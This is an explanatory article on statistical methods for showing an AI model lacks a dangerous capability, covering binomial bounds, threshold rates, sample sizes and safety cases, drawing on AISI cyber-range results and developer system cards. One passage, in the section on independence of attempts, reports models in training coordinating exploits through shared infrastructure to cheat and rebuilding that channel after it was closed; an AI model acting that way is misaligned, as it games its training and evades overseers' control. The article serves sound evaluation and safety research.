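# Statistical design and sample sizes for showing that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

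## What it means to show that a model lacks a capability

Before a developer releases a new AI model, its staff or a government institute may test whether the model can do something that would cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Researchers call such a test a dangerous-capability evaluation. Suppose a model tries to break into a simulated company network twenty times, starting afresh each time, and always fails. Whoever decides on release can use those failures to support a claim about how often the model succeeds, but not the stronger claim that it cannot succeed. The statistics of these evaluations mostly concern how to state the weaker claim and how many failures are needed to support it.

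A *task* is one problem that the evaluators give the model, here a particular simulated network. An *attempt* is one run of the model on one task, which the evaluators score as a success or a failure. The *success rate*, p, is the probability that an attempt succeeds, for a stated model, set of tasks, tools and computing budget. Evaluators can only estimate p, using the share of attempts that succeed. The *threshold rate*, p0, is the lowest success rate at which the capability counts as present. *Clearance* is the conclusion that p is below p0.

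### What a success proves and what failures limit

One genuine success shows that a model can do a task. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a completed task as conclusive evidence of this and as a lower bound on what the model can do. A run of failures, however long, can't prove that the model is unable to do the task, because the next attempt might succeed.

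In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the strongest models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, one of two cyber ranges (simulated networks for a model to attack) that AISI had built. Cooling Tower centres on industrial control technology, but AISI cautioned in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems, since the model had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. A claim in April that Claude Mythos Preview lacked the capability would therefore have been wrong within weeks, while a claim limited to the April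 checkpoint and its budget would still be true.

A run of successes and an equally long run of failures bound a model's success rate equally tightly. In December 2026 AISI published results on Zero Energy, a harder range with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and that the two newer models solved the range in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on the range were below about 78 per cent, twelve straight successes would occur less than one time in twenty. Twelve straight failures would be equally strong evidence against any rate above 22 per cent. A success rate of 78 per cent is ample for calling a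 capability present, but knowing that the rate is probably no more than 22 per cent is a poor reason to call the ability to take over a network absent.

Successes have conditions attached as well. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several for Zero Energy: the models ran with their safeguards disabled, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services that they should have had to fight their way to. What the runs prove is that these models can seize the research domain of this network from that starting position. (AISI itself called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", in words that The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quoted.)

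So "lacks the capability" has to mean "succeeds less often than a stated rate, on stated tasks, with stated effort". AISI's May report gives a complete statement of a positive result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite and the model runs in AISI's own set-up with 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). A claim that the model lacks the capability needs the same parts, but with an upper limit on the success rate. For example, it could state that the model succeeds in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts at tasks like these, in the same set-up and with the same token budget.

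The finding should state how much effort the model was allowed, because more effort can reverse it. AISI's suite has six tasks that it estimates would take an expert over eight hours. Under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt and the sixth only on some attempts. When AISI removed the cap, the model solved the sixth every time too. The choice of tasks also matters, because evaluators can't let an amateur try to build a bioweapon. They instead use *proxy tasks*, safer problems that should track the dangerous ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a multiple-choice test on the steps of synthesising a pathogen, and acknowledges that capability thresholds are often fairly abstract. A policy that forbids "meaningful help to novices", for instance, doesn't specify p0, so someone has to choose it.

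### The binomial model

The usual model for a run of scored attempts is the binomial distribution, which also describes tosses of a biased coin. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of exactly k successes in n attempts is

P(k successes) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n attempts succeed. For a run without any success, k = 0 and the formula shrinks to (1 − p)ⁿ: the model fails with probability 1 − p, n times running. Twenty attempts give these figures.

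| True success rate | Chance of twenty failures in twenty |
|---|---|
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 14% | 5% |
| 20% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 0.08% |

A model that breaks into the network in 5 per cent of attempts, on average, has a better than one-in-three chance of recording no successes in the opening example. That result is, however, strong evidence against a success rate of 30 per cent.

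These numbers depend on two assumptions. One is that attempts are independent, so that once p is known, the result of one attempt doesn't help predict the result of another. This assumption is doubtful when evaluators use twenty attempts at a single network to draw a conclusion about networks in general. If the network contains an obstacle that the model cannot pass, as Cooling Tower's IT sections may have been in April, attempts two to twenty add little information to the first. Attempts are also not independent if models can communicate between runs. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a timeline of events at OpenAI in 2026 in which models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat, and rebuilt the channel within days of its closure.

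The other assumption is that the success rate stays constant from attempt to attempt. It fails if the evaluators improve the prompt halfway through, swap in a newer checkpoint or cut the budget for the last few runs. Evaluators also need a rule for broken runs. An infrastructure fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, so its tally covers only completed runs. In a study meant to show that a model lacks a capability, scoring such a run as a failure would lower the observed success rate for a reason unrelated to the model.

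### Which hypothesis the data must overturn

A textbook significance test starts from the assumption that nothing is there (the drug has no effect, the two groups do not differ) and gives up that assumption only when the data make it hard to maintain. Carried over to dangerous capabilities, this order starts from the assumption that the model is harmless. A developer could then "find no evidence" of danger by testing very little: a single failed attempt would do. Safety needs the opposite starting point:

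- Null hypothesis, which stands until the data overturn it: p ≥ p0, the capability is present.
- Alternative hypothesis, which the evaluators must earn: p < p0.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, formalise negative claims as a one-sided test of this sort. The evaluators fix p0 and the risk they will accept of clearing a dangerous model, often 5 per cent. After the attempts, they compute the probability of seeing that many successes or fewer if p were exactly p0. They clear the model only if this probability is no greater than the accepted risk. They need to check only p0, because a model with a higher p is even less likely to produce so few successes.

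With p0 at 5 per cent, a model whose true success rate equals p0 would have a 36 per cent probability of failing all twenty attempts, so the twenty failures do not clear the model. Had the evaluators set p0 at 20 per cent beforehand, the probability would be 1.2 per cent and the same record would clear it. "No success observed" therefore can't be interpreted without the threshold and the number of attempts. With the hypotheses in this order, a small study makes it harder for the party that wants to release the model to make its case. After one failed attempt at the 5 per cent threshold, the probability is still 95 per cent. This is useful because evaluators may face commercial pressure to pick tasks on which the model does badly. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) lists that danger among the ways such an argument can fail.

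"No significant difference" from an older model is a worse substitute, since a model that has already succeeded can pass. Suppose a model already on the market fails in all twenty attempts to break in, while a new one succeeds in four of twenty. Fisher's exact test, the standard comparison for small counts like these, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.11, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level, even though the new model has shown that it can break in. The test starts from the assumption of no difference, and forty attempts were too few to reject it.

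The same caution applies to a biology result cited by CSIS, a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of AI help on completing a multi-step procedure. This result alone shows only that the data are compatible with no effect. A clearance would also need to state how large an effect the data are compatible with. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and report that several widely cited negative findings are underpowered at the thresholds implied by those studies' own policy claims. In other words, the studies were too small to have had a good chance of reaching a clearance even if the model was harmless.

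### Two errors, and who pays for each

Evaluators can make a *false clearance*, which means passing a model whose success rate is at or above p0, or they can fail to clear a harmless model. A design's *clearing probability* is the chance that it clears a model whose true success rate is some stated value below p0. For a given number of attempts, a rule that makes one error less likely makes the other more likely. Adding attempts without allowing more successes makes false clearances less likely, but it also makes harmless models less likely to be cleared. If the rule requires twenty failures in twenty attempts, a model with a success rate of exactly 5 per cent passes 36 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 1 per cent passes 82 per cent of the time. If it requires sixty failures in sixty, the 5 per cent model passes just under 5 per cent of the time and the 1 per cent model passes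 55 per cent of the time.

A false clearance mostly harms people who had no part in the decision. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, and a capable model that was wrongly cleared would have similar victims. The mistake is also hard to reverse. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer cannot effectively take an open-source model offline once people have copied it, and that there are strong incentives against withdrawing even a model that runs on the developer's own servers.

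Failure to clear a model delays the developer, reduces its revenue, and keeps the model from people who would have put it to good use. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed its Astra model over its hacking abilities, and days later gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reports that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates across frontier models. Excessive caution causes more of this kind of trouble, although Astra itself was hardly a harmless model wrongly held back. A developer can usually correct a failure to clear with more testing, which is a good reason to start by assuming that the capability is present. The acceptable risk of false clearance depends instead on how bad the harm would be.

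### The inability argument in a safety case

A clearance is one part of a larger justification for release. A growing number of researchers want that justification to be a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments available for AI into four kinds, using the example of a diamond that a robber might steal. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service vouches for its safety (deference).

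In their inability argument, a red team (people who play the attacker) lists the ways in which users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained them. The red team then designs proxy tasks so that a model that fails them could not cause a catastrophe in any of those ways. The developer shows that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of how to do them. The argument also depends on the claims that fine-tuning brings out what the model can do, that the model will not acquire the ability while in use, and that the red team was about as inventive as real attackers would be.

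Statistical clearance supports only one of these steps, the claim that the model cannot do the proxy tasks. Even if thousands of careful attempts show a success rate below one in a thousand, the result is of little use if the tasks were the wrong ones. Goemans and colleagues treat the steps separately in their argument about cyberattacks. They start from a specific danger, such as a technical non-expert finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, then choose suites of hacking puzzles as proxies and set the pass mark by what human attackers of different skill can do. They decline to put a number on the acceptable overall risk because they do not think evaluation results can yet be reliably tied to one. That seems right, since a success rate below 5 per cent on puzzles is not a probability of disaster. But they regret that the claims in their template are simply true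 or false, and suggest attaching probabilities to them. A clearance comes close to this for the claim about the proxy tasks, since it has a threshold rate and a known risk of error.

AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* observes that people implicitly make an inability argument whenever they use capability evaluations to show that a system is safe, and that confidence in the argument should drop as results approach the threshold. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a margin of safety, which a developer can demonstrate by testing the model on easier versions of the task. A model that fails even those is further from being dangerous than one that fails only the full version. They rate the argument as strong for weak systems and expect it to fail as systems improve. It already largely fails in the cyber domain for GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over Zero Energy in all twelve runs,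 so a developer would have to base its safety case there on safeguards instead.

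## Choosing the success rate that must be ruled out

Evaluators can't test whether p is below p0 until someone has chosen p0, but developers write their danger thresholds in words. For example, the September 2026 *system card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's report on what the models can do and how it tested them, defines a capability called CB-1. A model has CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

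To turn that definition into a percentage, evaluators must choose a threat scenario, a proxy task, a scoring rule and a rate, and they lose something with each choice. For example, if the threat scenario is two biology graduates who want to grow a known virus in a rented laboratory, a clearance covers only that route to harm.

Anthropic's automated tests for CB-1 use proxy tasks: two long exercises in planning how to acquire a pathogen, a set of virology questions with images, and a test of designing DNA fragments that get past DNA suppliers' screening. None of them involves growing a virus, and they cover only parts of a longer chain. If a plot has five necessary steps and each works half the time, independently of the others, the whole plot works about 3 per cent of the time. A high score on one step is therefore compatible with a low success rate for the whole plot. Failure on a step is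 more informative, because the plot can't succeed more often than its hardest step does, unless the attacker can get that step done some other way, such as by hiring a chemist.

The scoring rule alone can decide the result. Anthropic asked experts to rate, from 0 to 4, how much Mythos 5.1 helped them develop a catastrophic scenario. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means its insights are comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biology experts' median rating was 2, and no expert has yet given any model a 4. The model therefore succeeded in at least half of the biology ratings if a 2 or higher counts as a success, but in none of them if only a 4 counts. Either threshold is defensible, so evaluators should choose one before they see the ratings.

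Evaluators still have to choose the rate, because "significantly" doesn't define how often is too often. "Help" implies a comparison with what the novice could do without the model, which calls for trials with human participants. Where the model works alone, evaluators can derive a rate from the number of tries an attacker will have.

### The attacker's number of tries

Suppose an attacker can make k independent tries, each with probability p of success. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

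P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Let q be the largest chance of at least one success that the evaluators are willing to tolerate. Setting the expression equal to q and solving for p gives the threshold rate:

p0 = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/k)

If q is 10 per cent and the attacker has one try, p0 is simply 10 per cent. If the attacker has 100 tries, p0 falls to about 0.105 per cent. To clear a model at 95 per cent confidence on failures alone, evaluators need n failures in a row, where n is large enough that a model at p0 would produce such a run no more than 5 per cent of the time. Since (1 − p0)ᵏ equals 1 − q, the requirement simplifies to

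n ≥ k · ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

For q = 10 per cent, the ratio of logarithms is about 28.4, so the evaluators need roughly 28 failures for every try they assume the attacker has.

| Attacker's tries (k) | Threshold rate (p0) | Failures in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 |
| 10 | 1.05% | 285 |
| 100 | 0.105% | 2,844 |
| 1,000 | 0.0105% | 28,434 |

A stricter q requires many more failures. If the evaluators tolerate only a 1 per cent chance of a successful attack, they need about 298 failures in testing for each try an attacker gets. The twenty failures in the opening example look weak by this standard, because they can't exclude a success rate of 13 per cent, and a model with that rate would almost certainly break in at least once in 100 tries. How strict q should be depends on how much worse it is to clear a dangerous model than to delay a safe one.

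A hundred attempts is a reasonable assumption. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, an attempt that used 2.5 million tokens, the cap in AISI's cyber suite, would cost between $20 and $100, so a hundred attempts would cost at most $10,000. This estimate does not include getting past the safeguards on Fable 5.2, which the attacker would also have to do.

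p0 therefore depends on what the model costs to run. If the price halves, the same budget buys twice as many tries, p0 roughly halves, and the evaluators need twice as many failures, even though the model is no better at the task. The blogger thezvi nearly makes this point in *Claude Opus 5*. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 to be about as capable as Mythos 5, and therefore below the thresholds that Mythos 5 had not passed. thezvi accepts this inference provided somebody has confirmed that half the price and greater speed don't change the answer, but they do change it for an attack that can be repeated cheaply.

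The tries can also come from different people. If a thousand people each try once and a single success would be a catastrophe, k is 1,000.

### When more tries help the attacker less

The formula fits an attacker who can recognise success and loses little by failing. For example, someone looking for a software flaw can install a copy at home, test exploits on it to see whether they work, and fail without anyone else noticing.

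A live network is less forgiving, because a failed attack may alert the defenders. Suppose that each failed try carries a probability d of getting the attacker shut out for good. With no other limit on the number of tries, the chance of ever succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p)·d)

If d is 5 per cent, keeping this chance below 10 per cent requires p to be below about 0.55 per cent, five times the threshold for 100 tries with no risk of detection. At that threshold, 541 failures in a row would be enough to clear a model. Evaluators can therefore run far fewer tests if they assume that defenders are alert, but they must also justify that assumption.

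With pathogens, an attacker may be unable to recognise success. If a novice asks a model for a hundred protocols, can't tell which would work and picks one at random, the chance of success is p, the same as with one try. Anthropic's testers saw signs of this difficulty with Mythos 5.1. Some of its yield and dose figures proved to be guesses, and users who didn't know how to challenge the model tended to carry its errors forward. The laboratory work is also slow and expensive. A single-try threshold may therefore be reasonable for one group of novices, but each additional group that completes a protocol adds a try.

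The formula also assumes that tries are independent. If the same obstacle blocks every try at a given target, a hundred tries count for far fewer than a hundred independent ones, and the formula overstates the danger. The overstatement is much smaller if the attacker can move on to other targets. If the attacker learns from each failure, p rises and the formula understates the danger. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes the general point that testers who fail to cause harm with a model can't simply conclude that outsiders would fail, since a bad actor may put in much more effort. Stating k makes at least part of that effort explicit.

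### How developers word the decision

The definitions of the two weapons thresholds in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, CB-1 and CB-2, do not include a success rate, a confidence level or a number of attempts. Anthropic finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, so it treats Mythos 5.1 as having the capability and adds protections such as classifiers that block dangerous requests in real time. A model crosses CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the work would otherwise require. Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2, citing weak ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration and mistakes that take expertise to catch.

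This vagueness makes it hard to interpret results. In one exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in using language models, planned how to protect a crop against an engineered pathogen. The biologists were plant pathologists in two teams and general microbiologists in the other three. The teams with plant pathologists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best microbiologist team beat one of the pathologist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that generalists largely overcame the expertise gap in this scenario. The result could be read as evidence for CB-2, or as showing only that five teams are too few to separate the groups or that a plant pathologist is not a world-leading specialist. If Anthropic had published a pass mark beforehand, readers would know which results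 counted as crossing the threshold.

The judgement relies heavily on comparison with earlier models instead. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, on the grounds that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the disqualifying weaknesses. Mythos 5.1 had itself shown "modest capability gains" over Mythos 5 and Opus 5. Each comparison may be sound, but small gains accumulate. Ten successive releases, each with a success rate 30 per cent above its predecessor's, would raise the rate almost fourteenfold. Testing against a fixed p0 would catch an increase that comparing each model with the last one might miss.

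Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. In an exercise with expert teams, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the verdict but objects that nobody outside the company knows what higher number would have triggered the threshold. The objection is a good one, since outsiders can't tell whether a 5 out of 10 for feasibility would have been enough.

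Anthropic uses a number for a different danger, the automation of AI research. One reason it gives for judging Mythos 5.1 below that threshold is that it sees no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress attributable to AI. A doubling is an effect size rather than a success rate, and Anthropic gives no confidence level, but outsiders can compare their own estimates with it. thezvi does so for Mythos 5.2, citing an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that tests advanced models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. Because the estimate extends above 2, it can't rule out a doubling. However, it concerned a different internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close in capability to the one behind Mythos 5.2.

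Outside evaluators don't necessarily fill the gap. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days and said that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

In its best-known decision, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a model is at this level if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI based its decision on several days of preliminary evaluations and on outside experts' assessments, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags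 possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet its new security requirements, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra its first model at the Critical level.

A company is right to say it "cannot rule out" a capability if it starts by assuming the capability is present and lacks the data to overturn that assumption. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) similarly says that OpenAI was no longer confident that the model fell below the level, but had not reached a final verdict. None of the three news accounts mentions a rate, a confidence level or a number of attempts that would have let OpenAI rule the capability out. Because the definition concerns what a model *can* do, evaluators who want to clear a model have to choose their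 own k. It should probably be large, because an attacker can often check an exploit in private and may need only one that works.

Google DeepMind's researchers describe the missing step most directly when they propose defining the capability levels at which misuse could occur and mapping each one to "some concrete, measurable score" on a set of tests. Their overview of misuse gives no such score, but it does identify one obstacle to setting one. Red teams can measure how difficult it is to get a dangerous capability out of a protected model, but relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

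A developer that states a rate before testing commits to what would count as a bad result, which an overall assessment made after the tests does not do. Developers could reply that a precise rate on imperfect proxy tasks would give a false sense of rigour. That worry is fair, but they can state a rate without claiming that it measures the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic has moved away from sharp thresholds. The blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.5 did not cross its upper thresholds for weapons and AI research, though it had trouble ruling them out. Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic puts less emphasis on thresholds that a test rules in or out and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview. By August, Anthropic's *Risk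 Report* (2026) listed updated thresholds for both AI research and novel weapons.

### Safety margins

The choice of p0 applies to the model as the evaluators ran it, and attackers may have better tools next year. Evaluators can allow for this by testing against a lower rate, p0/m, where m is the factor by which they think later tools could multiply the success rate. If p0 is 10 per cent and m is 5, they test against 2 per cent and need 149 failures in a row instead of 29. Harmless models are also more likely to fail this stricter test. One with a true success rate of 1 per cent passes the 29-failure test 75 per cent of the time and the 149-failure test only 22 per cent of the time. Evaluators can instead get a margin by using easier versions of the tasks, as Clymer and colleagues recommend, without having to rule out such low rates.

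The margin m is a guess. Statistical confidence accounts for chance variation in the attempts, but not for improvements from tools that nobody has built yet. Those improvements can be large. When Google's Project Naptime gave a language model better tools for finding software flaws, the model's score on one class of tests rose from 5 to 100 per cent, so a margin that allowed for a doubling would have been too small by a factor of ten.

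But leaving out the margin means guessing that m is 1, which is the least plausible value. Evaluators can make a better guess by rerunning old models with new tools and measuring how much their success rates rise. They can also build some of the margin into the test. DeepMind's researchers suggest giving a red team advantages that real attackers would lack, such as full knowledge of a model's protections. Anthropic ran many of its biology tests on a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

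The required size of m also depends on how long the clearance has to last. In its original Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind aimed to retest models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress, with warning levels low enough to leave a buffer until the next test. This works only if capabilities grow fairly smoothly. DeepMind's researchers assume that they do, relative to computing power and research effort, but they also think it plausible that AI will speed up research until developers have very little calendar time to react. In that case, a margin measured in months would be less reliable than one measured in computing power. For a model whose weights anyone can download, the margin has to cover every tool that people will ever build around it.

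A developer can also keep safeguards in place after clearing a model. Anthropic restricted access to some of Mythos 5.1's biology research capabilities even though it had judged the model to be below CB-2. These restrictions reduce the harm if the judgement was wrong, so less depends on the guess about m. But they also limit legitimate researchers, even if the judgement was right.

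## How many failed attempts are enough when the number is fixed in advance

Once evaluators have chosen the threshold rate p0, they can work out how many failures would clear a model before running a single attempt. The simplest plan is to fix the number of attempts, n, and clear the model only if every attempt fails. If α is the risk of false clearance that they accept, they need

(1 − p0)ⁿ ≤ α

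Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p0), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p0)

Evaluators round the answer up to a whole number.

| Threshold rate (p0) | Failures needed at α = 10% | At α = 5% | At α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of attempts required depends far more on the threshold rate, p0, than on the accepted risk, α. Cutting p0 to a tenth multiplies the number by about ten, while cutting α from 5 to 1 per cent increases it by only about half. Evaluators who can run enough attempts for a 5 per cent risk can therefore often run enough for 1 per cent, but may not be able to run enough for a lower threshold rate.

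### What a run of failures rules out

Solving the same inequality for the rate gives the highest success rate that n failures leave open:

upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n)

At α = 5 per cent, the twenty failures in the opening example leave open any rate up to 14 per cent. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the upper bound after n failures is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule is slightly cautious. For ten failures it gives 30 per cent where the exact figure is 26, and by 59 failures the two nearly agree (5.1 and 5.0 per cent). Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in 1983, in an article titled *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* that Hanley and Lippman-Hand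 stressed that seeing no adverse events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

When some attempts succeed, evaluators need the more general bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For k successes in n attempts, the upper bound is the rate p at which the probability of k or fewer successes equals α. For k = 0 this reduces to the formula above, and for larger k a computer solves for p. The bound is exact in the sense that it uses the binomial distribution itself. The usual "estimate plus or minus two standard errors" relies on a bell-curve approximation, which fails when there are no successes. The estimate and its standard error are then both zero, so the interval has no width and the model looks perfectly safe.

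Software often reports a two-sided 95 per cent interval, which allows a 2.5 per cent risk of error at each end. If all ten attempts fail, the upper end of that interval is 31 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for a one-sided bound at 5 per cent risk. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The two-sided exact interval for the rate runs from 0.33 to 3.09 per cent, while the one-sided bound at 5 per cent risk is about 2.8 per cent. Against a 3 per cent threshold, the one-sided bound would therefore clear the model and the two-sided interval would not. A clearance only needs to protect against a rate that is too high, so the one-sided bound is the natural choice, provided the evaluators settle on it beforehand.

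AISI's first cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. If another model failed all ten, AISI could rule out only success rates above 26 per cent. A model with a 10 per cent success rate would fail all ten attempts 35 per cent of the time. AISI would need 29 straight failures to rule out that rate.

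Some analyses of this range have even fewer than ten attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the range as a single task with nine milestones and reuses data from five runs, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens. Five failures would leave open any success rate up to 45 per cent. Evaluators can seldom make hundreds of attempts at tasks this long, and a handful of failures cannot support a strong claim that the capability is absent, however impressive the range is.

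### Plans that allow a few successes

The zero-success plan needs the fewest attempts for a given p0 and α, but harmless models often fail it. With p0 at 5 per cent, for example, a model with a true success rate of 1 per cent passes a 59-attempt test only 55 per cent of the time.

Evaluators can fix this by allowing some number of successes, c, and making more attempts to compensate. They choose the smallest n for which a model at p0 would record c or fewer successes with probability no greater than α:

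Σ C(n, i) · p0ⁱ · (1 − p0)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ α, summing over i from 0 to c

For p0 = 5 per cent and α = 5 per cent, the plans compare as follows.

| Successes allowed (c) | Attempts (n) | Clearing probability at a true rate of 0.5% | At 1% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 74% | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 92% | 76% | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 98% | 87% | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 99% | 93% | 63% |

All four plans clear a model at the threshold no more than 5 per cent of the time. The plans with more attempts are more likely to clear harmless models, and the gain is fairly large at first relative to the added testing. Allowing two successes instead of none roughly doubles the number of attempts and raises the probability of clearing a model with a 1 per cent success rate from 55 to 87 per cent. Accepting less confidence reduces the number of attempts needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies the reliability of policies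 trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), gives sizes of 45, 77, 105 and 132 runs for zero, one, two and three observed failures of the policy, at 90 per cent confidence and a 5 per cent threshold.

The closer the true success rate is to the threshold, the more attempts evaluators need. If a harmless model succeeds 2 per cent of the time, they need 234 attempts, with up to six successes allowed, to clear it about 80 per cent of the time. Evaluators should therefore estimate the model's success rate before choosing a plan, perhaps from a small pilot that they leave out of the final count. If the estimate is just under p0, they will know before paying for the test that no affordable plan will clear the model reliably.

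Evaluators may reasonably clear a model that has broken into a network, even though one success proves that it can, if they derived p0 from the number of tries an attacker has. They have then already accepted any success rate below p0, and a rate of 1 per cent produces occasional successes. A success is more worrying if it reveals a reusable method. If the model's transcript contains a working exploit that anyone can copy, the next attacker's success rate will be much higher than the measured rate. Evaluators should read the transcript of every success before applying the rule, and a reusable method is a good reason to withhold clearance however few successes there were.

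The evaluators must also choose c before they see any results. Suppose they plan for 59 failures in 59 attempts but get one success, so they make another 34 attempts and switch to the one-success plan. Each plan on its own has a false-clearance risk just under 5 per cent, but switching like this raises the risk to 7.5 per cent, because a dangerous model gets a second chance to pass.

### Failures at the milestones of a long task

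Forty failures can support a much lower limit on the success rate if evaluators spread them across the stages of one long task, but only under strong assumptions. Phuong and colleagues (2024) used this approach to test whether AI agents could spread on their own, for example by setting up their own infrastructure. They divided each task into ordered milestones and ran the agent ten times at each one, with all earlier milestones already completed. On a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone.

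Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, worked out what such a record shows at 97.5 per cent confidence. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would be compatible with a success rate as high as 8.8 per cent. But to finish the task in one go, the agent must pass all four milestones in succession, so its overall success rate is the product of four probabilities. The highest product compatible with the forty failures is 0.088 to the fourth power, or about 1 in 16,600.

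The implication for a real attack depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose it gets B attempts, each at one milestone, and every failure sends it back to the beginning. To finish, it needs four successes in a row, and that run can end at any of B − 3 points. The chance of finishing is therefore at most B − 3 times the product, which stays below 1 per cent for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the four successes need not be consecutive, and the same forty failures keep the chance below 1 per cent for no more than 10 attempts.

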